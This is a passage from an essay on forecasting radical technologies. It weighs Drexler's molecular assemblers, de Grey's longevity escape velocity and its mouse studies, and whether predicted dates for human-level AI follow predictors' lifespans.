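Small machines are also fast. A part a million times smaller travels a millionth of the distance in each movement, so at the same speed it makes a million times as many movements a second. Drexler expected about a million chemical steps per second. Even so, a single arm adding one carbon atom per step would need 1.6 billion years to make a gram of diamond. His original proposal therefore relied on assemblers that copy themselves. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* compares them to potatoes, which contain intricate molecular machinery but cost less than a dollar a pound because a potato can make more potatoes. If an assembler could copy itself in a day, forty days of doubling would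 produce about 10¹² of them, enough to make the gram of diamond in about half a day. On this reasoning, the world would change soon after somebody built the first assembler.

### From possible to soon

Drexler moves from possibility to timing in one sentence of his first chapter. He writes that the laws of nature leave plenty of room for progress, and that the pressures of world competition "are even now pushing us forward". Only the claim about competition bears on timing, and it concerns governments and companies. Later in the chapter he asks how far off molecular robot arms are, and answers only that researchers have taken some steps and have much left to do.

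Competition speeds up a project only if the competitors believe in it. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters in *Chemical & Engineering News* in which Drexler debated the chemist Richard Smalley. Drexler complained that the mistaken belief that molecular manufacturing was impossible had held back American work on it. He added that uncoordinated science projects could never achieve it, and called for a coordinated effort. If he was right, competition had done little to speed up the work.

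The idea that each tool helps to build the next is better support, because technology often does develop that way. But it gives only the order of the steps, not how long each would take. If there were ten steps and each took two to ten years, the whole sequence would take 20 to 100 years, and any failed step would add more. By 1986 biochemists had designed protein chains of a few dozen amino acids, and nobody knew how many steps remained.

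In his foreword to Drexler's book, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky agreed with the writer Arthur C. Clarke that nobody can predict technology in detail more than about fifty years ahead. One reason, he thought, is that people who could foresee a technology in that much detail could probably build it much sooner. To properly predict when an assembler will be built, a forecaster would need to know which reactions work and which parts hold together, which is much of what an engineer would need to know to build one.

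In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann separates two kinds of possibility that this argument tends to merge. He defines something as physically possible if it contradicts no law of nature, and technically possible if people can build it. He thinks many promises about nanotechnology rest on the unexamined assumption that engineers can build whatever physics permits.

### Smalley's fingers

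Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, thought assemblers were physically impossible. He called his objections "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". When a chemist adds an atom to a structure, ten or twenty neighbouring atoms take part in the reaction, and each can move in three directions. He concluded that an assembler would have to control all of them at once, but that its fingers, also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit in the space, and the atoms would stick to them.

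Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes also build molecules without them. Bonds between the atoms in a reacting molecule already hold them in place, so a machine only has to bring the right molecule to the right spot.

Smalley used the comparison with enzymes against Drexler. Enzymes need water, he wrote, and nothing that works in water can make a crystal of silicon, or steel, or most of the other materials that modern technology needs. He concluded that the assembler would either be limited to roughly what living things can make, or depend on a kind of chemistry that scientists had failed to find for centuries. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes and no water. Chemists already made metals, semiconductors and diamond by other methods, and he proposed to add precise positioning to such reactions.

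In his last letter, Smalley compared pushing molecules together to make them react to pushing a boy and a girl together and expecting them to fall in love. He argued that the molecules will react, but usually not in the way the engineer wants. Drexler had said that the engineer could then try different conditions or choose a different product. Smalley said he had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very short list of reactions would work reliably.

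The argument about fingers is weak, and Smalley had half conceded it six years earlier. In *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* (1997), he told Pescovitz that with a catalyst or enzyme at the end of the finger, "I think you can do it". His claim about water was also too strong. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) notes that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in a watery environment. But his question about the length of the list was good. Drexler could answer it with calculations, but only experiments could settle it. The New Atlantis (2004) judged that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's version of nanotechnology. Even if that is right, it supports only the claim that assemblers are possible.

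### Soft machines and rigid ones

The British physicist Richard Jones made a more careful criticism in *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004). He accepted that Drexler's rigid machines probably break no physical law, but he doubted whether living cells are good evidence for them.

Engineering works differently at the scale of molecules. Water resists a tiny object so strongly that momentum hardly matters, and molecules constantly jostle it at random (Brownian motion). Surfaces also attract each other so strongly that a miniature submarine would probably stick to the first thing it touched. Cells make use of all this. Random motion carries molecules to where the cell needs them, sticky surfaces pull proteins together into larger structures, and molecular motors work by changing shape. Jones argued that ribosomes show soft, wet machines can work, and that anyone who wants powerful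 nanotechnology should copy them. He called Drexler's approach the least likely to succeed.

Drexler's designs avoid water by sealing the machinery in a near-perfect vacuum, with stiff parts and atomically smooth surfaces. In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, Jones questioned whether that would be enough. Small diamond clusters sometimes rearrange their surfaces into something like graphite, so the machine parts might not keep their shape. The friction estimates in *Nanosystems* were much too low in the cases where Jones could compare them with detailed simulations. He accepted Drexler's calculation that the tip of one arm could be steady enough, but in a complete machine the supports shake too. A sealed factory also has to take in raw materials while keeping out essentially every molecule of water and oxygen, which requires far more selectivity than the pumps in cell membranes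 need.

Jones's last challenge was to Drexler's proposed route, which would begin with wet, protein-based machines and move on to dry ones made of diamond. Jones did not see how anyone could make that move, because the two kinds of machine need incompatible environments and design principles. If he is right, the early tools on Drexler's route don't help to build the later ones, and progress with proteins is weak evidence of how soon assemblers will arrive.

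In *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008), Drexler's allies Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle answered a later article by Jones, writing that several of his points were well-known research challenges, "not showstoppers". That may be so, but research challenges take time to solve, which affects when the technology could arrive. When an interviewer later asked Jones how much progress anyone had made on his list, he replied "Not a great deal", according to the Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*. Software had helped with the first few problems, but that work seemed to have stopped around 2008.

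Supporters blame the absence of results on a lack of money. In the comments on Jones's blog post *We will have the power of the gods*, one of them argued that when there is almost no effort, the absence of results is not evidence either way about the goal. This is a fair defence of the claim that assemblers are possible, but it doesn't support the claim that they are near, since a project that nobody funds will probably take longer. Jones's explanation was that very few scientists applied for grants because very few thought the idea had any chance of working. He said he would reject a $50 million proposal if he had to referee one, but would suggest $2 million for preliminary studies.

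### What the National Academies could predict

In 2003 the US Congress asked for a study of whether molecular self-assembly could be used in manufacturing. The National Research Council, which carries out studies for the US National Academies, widened the question to include systems like Drexler's.

Its committee found that self-assembly, in which molecules join up by themselves, already worked for materials and simple devices. But simple self-assembly has no way to correct errors. If each join goes wrong once in a million times, a product with a million joins comes out perfect about 37 per cent of the time, and one with twenty million joins about twice in a billion. Complex products therefore need further control, such as sorting out the bad parts or guiding the good ones into place. Drexler's machines would provide this control by positioning every molecule.

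The committee found no error in Drexler's physics, but it did not endorse his conclusions. It said that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions the systems he proposed would manage, their error rates, speed and efficiency, or the best research path towards them. A computer model may show that a structure would be stable once it existed without showing how to build it. The committee recommended funding experiments that would connect the theory to something a laboratory could demonstrate.

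It compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on exploring space with rockets, and to studies of space elevators, which would lift cargo into orbit along a cable. The first satellite was launched 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, and nobody has built a space elevator.

### The dates and what researchers had built

Smalley's rule of thumb, which Drexler quoted back at him in 2003, was that a scientist who calls something impossible is probably wrong, and one who calls it possible is probably underestimating how long it will take. Asked in 1997 when nanotechnology would take off, Smalley said there was no sensible way to tell.

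Drexler had been less cautious. In a 1993 contribution to *Wired*, which Elon University keeps in a collection of old predictions, he wrote that trends in miniaturisation pointed to devices of molecular size around 2015, and that with such devices a million 1993 supercomputers would fit in a pocket. The best-known feat of atomic construction was then the name "IBM", which physicists at the company had spelled with 35 xenon atoms on a very cold metal surface. In 2015 the transistors in the most advanced chips had gates about twenty nanometres long, while a small molecule measures about one nanometre. A good phone that year did arithmetic roughly as fast as one leading supercomputer of 1993.

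This date came from a trend in electronics, so its timing rested on the argument from exponential trends rather than the argument from physical possibility. The trend was a poor basis for predicting when assemblers would arrive, because chipmakers use light to print patterns on silicon. If they had reached molecular dimensions in 2015, they would have had very small transistors, but not necessarily an assembler. The National Research Council made a similar projection in 2006. If the finest details that factories could make kept halving every five years, they would reach atomic size in about forty years, or around 2046. The committee added that the actual course depended on many unpredictable factors.

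In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools against poverty, pollution and disease. By 2003, researchers had used the tip of a scanning microscope to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. In 2004, scientists connected with an Australian quantum-computing project placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. Both experiments were impressive but extremely slow. Other advocates promised assemblers within fifteen years, which Jones called "simply not credible" in the discussion under his six challenges.

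The physicist Philip Moriarty, who works with such microscopes, thought Smalley's chemical objections to Drexler were flawed, but his timetable was much longer than Kurzweil's. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he hoped researchers might hand such work over to a computer by 2040. Kurzweil expected nanobots in people's brains around 2030.

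As of 2026 nobody has built an assembler, but Drexler was right about proteins. AI programs now predict how most natural proteins fold, and biochemists routinely design new ones, work that earned the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Placing atoms in silicon has also advanced. In 2025 the Sydney company Silicon Quantum Computing reported an eleven-qubit processor made with phosphorus atoms positioned in a silicon crystal. But the technique puts one kind of atom into one kind of crystal, while an assembler would have to build many different structures, including the parts of other machines. Nobody has yet progressed from designing proteins to building rigid machines, a step Jones thought impossible.

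### How "nanotechnology" came to mean almost anything small

Drexler made the word "nanotechnology" famous in the 1980s as a name for what assemblers would do. (The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had used it in 1974 for very precise machining.) Within twenty years, most people who worked in nanotechnology were doing something else. The official American definition, which the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) reproduces, depends on the scale of the work, and Jones gives the usual range as 1 to 100 nanometres. The definition therefore covers much ordinary chemistry and materials science. The products Jones listed in 2004 included stain-resistant trousers, better sun creams and tennis rackets reinforced with carbon nanotubes. He wrote that many successes credited to nanotechnology came from years of work in conventional fields.

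In *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, Keiper (2003) described the "strange dual meaning" of the word "nanotechnology", an ambiguity that suited people on both sides. The New Atlantis reported that when politicians in Washington discussed nanotechnology's industrial potential, they had Drexler's molecular manufacturing in mind and thought they were investing in it. Researchers with more modest aims benefited from the excitement. Drexler adopted "molecular manufacturing" as a separate name for his own goal, yet he told Smalley that current efforts in protein engineering, organic synthesis and several other fields "constitute progress toward molecular manufacturing".

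Some advances in nanotechnology are relevant to how near assemblers are, such as better control of single atoms, which an assembler would need. But sun creams would have improved whether assemblers were twenty years away or two hundred, so their success is hardly evidence that assemblers are near. Specialists also did not become more hopeful as their expertise grew. The Harvard chemist George Whitesides, a pioneer of self-assembly, told MIT Technology Review that there was no more enthusiasm for most of Drexler's ideas than at the beginning, and if anything less, because scientists now knew more about making things at that scale.

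Drexler's goal had changed too. In 1986 he wrote about assemblers that copy themselves. By 2003 he was proposing desktop factories with tiny conveyor belts and no free-roaming robots, but Smalley was still attacking the robots. The factories are arguably safer, but a forecast for self-copying assemblers doesn't necessarily apply to them.

### If and then

Nordmann was more interested in how people talked about assemblers than in whether the machines would work. He noticed a kind of sentence that begins with "if" and ends with a demand. One example, which he attributes to an advocacy group called the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, is that if molecular manufacturing is achievable within 20 to 50 years, we need to prepare for global abundance and reorganise our economies. The technology is a possibility at the start of the sentence, but by the end it has become a fact that we must deal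 with now. The debate about how to prepare then makes the technology seem more likely, although nobody has learned anything new about the chemistry.

Nordmann also accused some writers of shifting the burden of proof. Bostrom had written that it was at least as unwarranted to assume that AI is impossible or thousands of years away as to assume the opposite, and that we should therefore consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years. Nordmann objected that a lack of proof that something is impossible is no reason to think it likely. His example is less convincing now, since human-level AI by the middle of the century no longer looks incredible. His logical point still holds, because people changed their minds in response to evidence about AI systems that nobody had in 2006.

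Nordmann's practical worry was that imagined futures use up scarce ethical attention that present technologies need. He contrasted nanotechnology with global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then asked what to do about it.

One reader of Jones's blog replied that not everybody has to work on the same possibilities. If there is a reasonable chance of sudden change, it makes sense for a few people to think about it early while others deal with present problems. Waiting for certainty could also mean acting too late. These are good reasons to study unlikely technologies, and Nordmann's criticism does not apply to someone who keeps the "if" in view, say by putting the chance of assemblers before 2050 at one in twenty and asking for a correspondingly small effort. But that person still needs a reason to choose one in twenty rather than one in two or one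 in a thousand, and the physics of assemblers does not provide that reason.

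## The argument from a bridge to later therapies: radical life extension

Aubrey de Grey's argument about ageing requires much less than Drexler's, which depended on somebody finishing a very difficult machine. He thinks people now alive can escape death from old age without a complete cure, because a first treatment only has to keep them alive until a better one arrives, and so on with each later treatment.

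Successive medical advances already extend some lives in a similar way. *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)* (Steele, 2026) describes a child of the 1950s whom the new vaccine saves from polio. In the 2000s, the same person avoids a heart attack by taking statins, which researchers developed in the 1970s and 1980s, and so is alive in the 2020s to receive a new cancer treatment.

In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) applied the idea to treatments for ageing itself. He regards ageing as damage from the body's normal chemistry and sorts it into seven types. He wants doctors to repair each type periodically, in a programme he calls Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS). If the first repairs lengthened healthy life by 30 per cent, the first patients would gain about twenty years. Researchers could use those years to develop repairs that add another 30 per cent.

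### Years used and years gained

Let R be the number of years a person can expect to live with today's medicine, and g the number of years that medical progress adds to R each year. The person uses up one year and gains g, so R changes by g − 1. Someone who starts with 30 years left would fare as follows:

| Years added per year (g) | Yearly change in R | When 30 years run out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | after 30 years |
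| 0.2 | −0.8 | after 37.5 years |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | after 60 years |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | after 300 years |
| 1 | 0 | never |

The last row of the table shows longevity escape velocity. Most of the benefit comes when g is near that threshold. Raising g from 0 to 0.5 adds 30 years, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds another 240.

People would still die at escape velocity. De Grey defined the threshold by the yearly risk of death, which rises by about 10 per cent with each year of age at the ages when most people die. If medicine cut the risk at every age by 10 per cent a year, each person's risk would stay roughly constant. An eighty-year-old with a one in 20 chance of dying each year would then live another 20 years on average, and a fifty-year-old with a one in 300 chance would live another 300.

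Actual gains are far below the threshold. Pereira (2024), in *Age reversal technologies in 2024, longevity escape velocity by 2029?*, says readers already regain about four months of every year. Steele says a couple of months, but that figure covers people of all ages, so it includes gains from saving children from infection, which don't extend the life of a seventy-year-old. In the United States, life expectancy at 65 rose from 13.9 years in 1950 to 19.6 in 2019, or about one month per year. That makes g about 0.08 for older Americans, so progress would have to be about twelve times as fast to reach the threshold.

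### Just in time or just too late

De Grey's argument therefore depends on g rising. Suppose it starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.02 every year, reaching 1 after forty years. A person with 15 years left at the start will die in about thirty years. A person with 17 years left will still have about one year left when g reaches 1, and their remaining time will then start to grow. Two more years of life expectancy at the start therefore make the difference between dying in about thirty years and, in theory, living indefinitely.

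The real boundary would be less sharp, because people who are very frail when they reach the threshold will probably die soon anyway. De Grey allowed for this, and estimated that if death rates fell by 10 per cent a year indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

The argument makes the technology near for the person listening, because it only has to arrive within her lifetime. A forty-year-old in a rich country has about forty years left, so escape velocity could arrive in the 2060s and still be soon enough for her. If she died the year before, she would miss the benefit entirely. Steele compares people who just miss it to an elf in Tolkien who oversleeps and reaches the harbour as the last ship to the Undying Lands disappears. De Grey preferred to stress those who would live to benefit, and according to National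 Geographic, he took to declaring that the first person to live to 1,000 was probably already alive.

Kurzweil turned the argument into advice in *Fantastic Voyage: Live Long Enough to Live Forever* (2004), written with the physician Terry Grossman. The book describes three bridges: present knowledge about health, then biotechnology, then nanotechnology and AI. *Lifetime and world-time in accelerated medicine*, a 2025 essay, describes Kurzweil's many pills and careful habits as a way to improve his chance of reaching the next stage of science, and gives Apple co-founder Steve Jobs as an example of someone who died too early.

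Looking after one's health is sensible whether escape velocity is ten years away or a thousand. The size of the reward gives people a reason to care when it will arrive, but it isn't evidence of the date. De Grey's two-step reasoning shows that a first therapy could be enough if a second followed in time. It doesn't establish when the first will arrive, and he wrote in 2004 that he did not know.

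### The dates and their conditions

De Grey and Kurzweil have nonetheless given dates, for several different events:

| Year of prediction | Predictor | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | De Grey | A dramatic life extension in middle-aged mice | High probability by 2014, with perhaps $100 million a year |
| 2004 | De Grey | Effective rejuvenation therapies for people | Probably not before 2029, possibly 2104 |
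| 2006 | De Grey | An end to the harmful effects of ageing | By 2031 |
| 2016 | Kurzweil | Escape velocity | About 2029 |
| About 2024 | De Grey | Escape velocity | An even chance by about 2035 to 2040 |
| 2026 | Kurzweil | Escape velocity | About 2032 |

The 2031 date comes from Live Science's *One Quest for Immortality Not Quite Science, Experts Say*, which in 2006 reported de Grey's claim that science could eliminate the harmful effects of ageing within 25 years. Two years earlier, he had given 25 years as a minimum rather than a maximum, writing that effective human therapies were at least that far away and could well be a hundred years away. In *Is SENS a farrago?* (2006), he wrote more vaguely of "a time frame of decades" that might give four-digit lifespans to many people already alive.

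In *The Future of Aging with Aubrey de Grey*, a podcast episode from around the time of his first large mouse study, de Grey gave an even chance of reaching escape velocity in 12 to 15 years. That is later than 2031, but he was predicting a different event and attached a probability to it, so it is hard to say exactly how much his forecast changed.

In a 2016 *Playboy* interview, Kurzweil expected escape velocity by around 2029. *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'* (Gefen, 2026) reports that he now expects it by about 2032. His predicted date moved three years later over ten years, so the remaining wait fell from thirteen years to six. The date is therefore not fully receding, and the prediction can soon be checked. Kurzweil is 78, so the date also falls within his likely lifetime.

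De Grey missed his date for the mice, but he never received the funding he had made a condition. *Aubrey de Grey on the Future of Longevity and Aging Research* puts the total cost of his first large mouse study at roughly $3.5 million, a small fraction of the $100 million a year he had asked for. The failure is therefore weak evidence about what full funding would have achieved, though it is good evidence that "ten years, given the money" was a poor guide to what would happen within ten years. Predicting when a therapy will arrive also requires estimating how likely the funding is.

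De Grey's plan for funding is partly circular, because it depends on a striking result in mice that he needs money to get. In *The Mouse That Could Change Everything*, he predicts that such a result would free other experts to talk about timescales without fear of losing their grants. Broadcasters would then take up the cause, voters would demand a war on ageing, and politicians would pay for one.

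### A thousand mice

De Grey calls the mouse milestone "robust mouse rejuvenation". In 2004 he defined it as trebling the remaining lifespan of mice from a long-lived strain, with treatment starting at two-thirds of their normal lifespan. For mice that usually live 30 months, that means starting at 20 months and adding 20 months to the 10 they have left. His LEV Foundation now uses an easier target. Its *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* requires treatment to start at 18 months or later and to add at least 12 months to both the average and the maximum lifespan. That would double the remaining life of an 18-month-old mouse.

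The foundation's first study began in early 2023 with 500 male and 500 female mice about 19 months old, which it compares to people of 60. It tested four treatments:

- rapamycin, a drug that imitates some effects of eating less
- a senolytic, a drug meant to kill worn-out cells that have stopped dividing
- a gene therapy for telomerase, an enzyme that maintains the ends of chromosomes
- transplants of blood stem cells from young mice

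The researchers divided the mice of each sex into ten groups of fifty. One group received all four treatments, four received a single treatment, four received every treatment but one, and one received none. Leaving out one treatment at a time lets researchers see whether it adds anything to the other three. Some of the control mice had sham procedures, in case the handling did harm. The researchers planned to kill twelve mice in each group for tissue samples, leaving at most 38 to live out their natural lifespans, so small differences between groups mean little.

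The early results looked very good, though LEV Foundation (2024) labelled them preliminary. In May 2024, 395 days after the start, 45 per cent of the females on all four treatments were still alive. The untreated females had fallen to that level after 238 days, so the treated ones took 1.66 times as long. The ratio for males was 1.50. De Grey's target was a ratio of 2, but in the foundation's update he called the effect "a good deal better than any other study I know of".

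The last mouse died on 12 February 2025, and the final result was much more ordinary. In a May update (LEV Foundation, 2025), de Grey called it a "qualified win" but said the study had extended life only about as much as calorie restriction and drugs that imitate it had done for decades. Average lifespan rose because more mice survived into old age, but the oldest mice did not live dramatically longer. The 2024 ratios were misleading because de Grey calculated them when about half of the treated mice were still alive, before anyone could know how long the hardiest would live.

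Among females, rapamycin alone did nearly as well as all four treatments together. Females that received everything except rapamycin survived as well as the best groups for a year, then died off quickly until their survival matched that of the controls. Among males, the full combination beat rapamycin alone for most of the study. The senolytic alone had no statistically significant effect in either sex, and the LEV Foundation suspects that the drug broke down in the gut.

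The foundation concludes that repair works but wears off, so the mice need repeated doses. The female results fit that conclusion, but they would also fit a treatment that briefly postpones death without repairing much. Yabluchanskiy (2026, *In the Footsteps of "Robust Mouse Rejuvenation"*) suspects that mice have a biological limit on lifespan and predicts that a second study will leave maximum lifespan roughly unchanged.

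The second study should help decide between them. The LEV Foundation plans to give 2,000 mice up to eight treatments, some of them repeatedly, in 20 combinations, for about $5 million. In 2023 it hoped to begin that year. It later expected to start in the second half of 2025, and its *Progress at LEVF* (2025) gave mid-2026 for the main phase, with significant results expected in 2028. All these dates depended on donations.

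Other researchers have extended the lives of old mice by similar amounts with simpler treatments. According to NIH's *GLP-1 treatment late in life extends lifespan in animal model*, the weight-loss drug semaglutide added nearly 100 days to the median lifespan of female mice that started it at 20 months. Such results can sound larger when measured from the start of treatment. The journal Aging reported that a two-drug treatment gave frail old male mice 73 per cent more life from that point, but increased their overall median lifespan by 14 per cent. Females did not live significantly longer.

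Even a clear success in mice might not lengthen human life by much. De Grey himself argued in 2004 that drugs that imitate starvation would probably add little more than the same number of months in people as in mice. Rapamycin, which produced most of the benefit in female mice, is one of these drugs. The twenty-year bridge depends on repair treatments that work in people, and the first study offers only modest support for repair in mice.

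### The biogerontologists' objections

In 2005 the biologist Huber Warner and 27 other scientists who study ageing published an attack on SENS in *EMBO Reports*. They pointed out that none of its proposed treatments had ever extended the life of any organism. They said the idea of turning old people into young ones within our lifetime was so implausible that informed scientists had no respect for it.

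De Grey (2005), in *Like it or not, life-extension research extends beyond biogerontology*, answered that his critics were judging engineering by the standards of science. He argued that repairing one type of damage might achieve little while the other types went on killing people, just as the separate parts of a car stay still when someone pours burning petrol on them, which nobody held against Henry Ford. He also wrote that his critics didn't know the earlier research behind SENS, and that people who don't know how much work has already been done are too pessimistic about how long the rest will take.

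The car comparison fairly answers the complaint about separate treatments, and the results in male mice give it a little support. De Grey explains why a lack of results from single treatments does not refute SENS, but he reports no result from the combination, whereas Ford could show his customers a working car. His point about pessimism also applies in reverse, because a forecaster who underestimates the remaining work will be too optimistic.

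A few months before this exchange, *MIT Technology Review* and a foundation de Grey had created offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist who could show that SENS was "so wrong that it was unworthy of learned debate". Three entries qualified, but none won. The five judges, who included the geneticist Craig Venter, decided in 2006 that most of the ideas in SENS were untested, so people could reasonably find them intriguing or doubt them. Venter added that the supporters of SENS had not made a compelling case either. The magazine gave $10,000 to the biologist Preston Estep and his colleagues for the best criticism. They replied in *Preston Estep et al. Dissent* (2006) that some of the central claims were directly contradicted by available evidence, not just untested.

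The contest set critics a very high standard. An idea can deserve debate and still have almost no chance of working within 25 years.

SENS has since become more respectable. *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* (2025) treats it as one of two especially relevant frameworks for research on ageing. Investors have put large sums into companies that hope to treat ageing, and Saudi Arabia's Hevolution Foundation planned to spend about $1 billion a year on the field. But Gems, Okholm and Lemoine (2024), in *Inflated expectations*, call the turn towards treatments premature because scientists still disagree about the basic biology of ageing. De Grey has always answered that a mechanic can repair damage without fully understanding what caused it. Who is right depends on whether all seven types of damage cause ageing or some are only symptoms.

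### Slowing gains

In 2024 the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues also challenged the prediction, using death rates from 1990 to 2019 in countries where people live longest. They found that life expectancy was rising more slowly than before. According to sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*, they expect at most 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men to reach 100. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024) reports that maximum lifespan did not change over the period.

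The likely reason is that the easiest gains have already been made. Clean water and vaccines saved children, who then had sixty or seventy years to live, while medicine now mostly saves old people, who soon die of something else. *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings* puts the yearly growth of American life expectancy at about 0.3 per cent fifty years ago and about 0.05 per cent recently. The yearly gain has therefore fallen from roughly 0.2 years to 0.04, or from about ten weeks to two. These figures cover the whole population, but they are moving away from a gain of one year per year.

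Advocates of radical life extension accept Olshansky's data but reject his conclusion. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough* argues that the old trend came from medicine that treated the symptoms of ageing, so we can't use it to predict what medicine aimed at the causes will do. In *Here we go again*, Ottsjo says Olshansky's paper has no evidence for the claim in its title that radical life extension is implausible this century. Olshansky does make an exception to his conclusion in case somebody finds a way to slow ageing substantially.

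So the two sides agree that existing medicine will not reach escape velocity. They disagree about whether a new kind of medicine will arrive, which cannot be settled from a trend in death rates. But anyone who dates escape velocity has to predict a sharp break from a trend that is currently going the wrong way, whereas Kurzweil could reach his date for human-level AI by extending a line on a chart.

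Later bridges may also be harder to build than the first, because a patient who has received the best available repairs will still carry whatever damage they could not reach. Fike (2026), in *Scientists May Have Found the Ultimate Limit of the Human Lifespan*, reports research suggesting that random mutations in DNA may limit lifespan even if doctors fix every reversible part of ageing. Steele notes that many estimates of a limit are around 150 years. Such a limit would still allow radical life extension, but g would shrink as people approached it and nobody would reach 1,000. De Grey expects researchers to foresee each new kind of damage and deal with it in time, which is possible but has no precedent.

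### AI as a short cut

The leaders of AI companies now offer a reason to expect the break. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. He thought this might double the human lifespan to about 150. Steele also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who thinks disease might end in about ten years. Kurzweil's date of 2032 also depends on AI, which he expects to search millions of possible drugs and simulate their effects.

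Amodei's figure amounts to a tenfold speed-up. Applied to the American gains after 65, it would raise g from about 0.08 to about 0.8. Over ten years, the remaining life expectancy of a person with 30 years left would fall by two years instead of nine. If the claim is true, progress would come close to escape velocity even without any treatment for ageing itself. At the slower recent pace, a tenfold speed-up would raise g only to about 0.4.

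The argument's weak point is the step from faster research to longer lives. AI can propose a drug in an afternoon, but doctors still have to give it to people and wait to see whether it works. A trial that measures whether healthy sixty-year-olds live longer takes decades, unless researchers find an earlier sign that reliably predicts lifespan. Better simulations may eventually replace some trials, though regulators would need good evidence that the simulations are accurate.

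Recent trials have produced impressive results against particular diseases. Steele lists a single-dose gene editor that sharply reduced cholesterol, and a gene therapy that doctors designed for one baby, who is developing well so far. In a trial of lab-grown cells for type 1 diabetes, ten of twelve patients no longer needed insulin injections. A vaccine tailored to each patient's tumour has worked well against melanoma. These treatments may raise g a little, but no trial tested whether they slow ageing.

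Most human research on ageing itself is still preliminary, as Gefen reports, and much of it targets specific age-related diseases. Kurzweil's date is six years away. By Bostrom's rule of thumb, a technology that near should already be in limited use, but no doctor can yet prescribe a treatment known to rejuvenate a person.

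## Whether predicted dates follow the predictor's hopes

Kurzweil may well live to see the year he gives for escape velocity. Critics of futurism have long suspected that people expect a technology soon because they want to be alive when it arrives. His date alone is not enough to tell whether they are right, since someone who never thought about his own death might have picked the same year. Several researchers have therefore collected many predictions, mostly of human-level AI, and looked for patterns.

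### Two hypotheses

The Maes-Garreau law is Kevin Kelly's conjecture that people who make favourable predictions about technology expect them to come true just within their own lifetimes. Kelly defined the Maes-Garreau point as the latest date a prediction can come true while the predictor is still alive, and put it one year before the end of the predictor's life expectancy. The fixed-distance hypothesis is that people predict the technology will arrive in about twenty years, whatever their age and whenever they make the prediction.

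Suppose three people make a prediction in 2010, and each expects to live to 80:

| Age in 2010 | Date under the Maes-Garreau law | Date at a fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2059 | 2030 |
| 60 | 2029 | 2030 |
| 75 | 2014 | 2030 |

The sixty-year-old's date fits both hypotheses, so only younger and older predictors help tell them apart. If the Maes-Garreau law were exactly true, each extra year of age would take a year off the predicted wait. If predictors always placed the technology a fixed number of years away, the wait would be the same at every age, and the same in 1960 as in 2010. If forecasters had good evidence for a particular year, their dates would agree and the wait would shrink as that year approached.

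### From a talk in Linz to a law

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. In 1993 she gave a talk in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point* quotes her colleague Rodney Brooks's account of the talk. Maes had found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted such copying, and compared each predicted date with the year the person would turn seventy. According to Brooks, the years matched in every case. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check how many people she included or how close the match was.

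Kelly then made his own list of people who had predicted the singularity. Half of them expected it before they died, but only because Kelly assumed everyone would live to 100. On that assumption, a forty-year-old who predicts any date in the next sixty years fits the law. Even so, half is less than the "most" in Kelly's statement of the law. He named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope and suspected that it affected predictions about other technologies too. Kelly admitted he had not researched many other predictions to confirm it.

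Lists like these are also hard to interpret if most predictors belong to one generation, because any date they share will fall at about the same point in all their lives. Kelly wrote that the average predicted date for the singularity was 2040, by which time most of the baby boomers, born around 1950, would be dead. The predictors might share that date because they had all extended the same trend in computer hardware, which Kelly also expected to reach the human level around 2040.

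Kelly suggested that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death, so they predict that whatever they can imagine will happen before they die. This explanation does not require them to want to live forever.

### Testing the law on AI predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a much larger collection of predictions. Two researchers had compiled it from literature published since 1950 for the Singularity Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It contained 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave some kind of date for human-level AI.

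Few of the 95 predictions were in a convenient form, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a predictor gave a 50 per cent chance, or the median answer to a survey. If someone gave a date only for partial or superintelligent AI, he used that date unchanged. For phrases such as "within thirty years", he had to judge whether the predictor meant a range or an end date.

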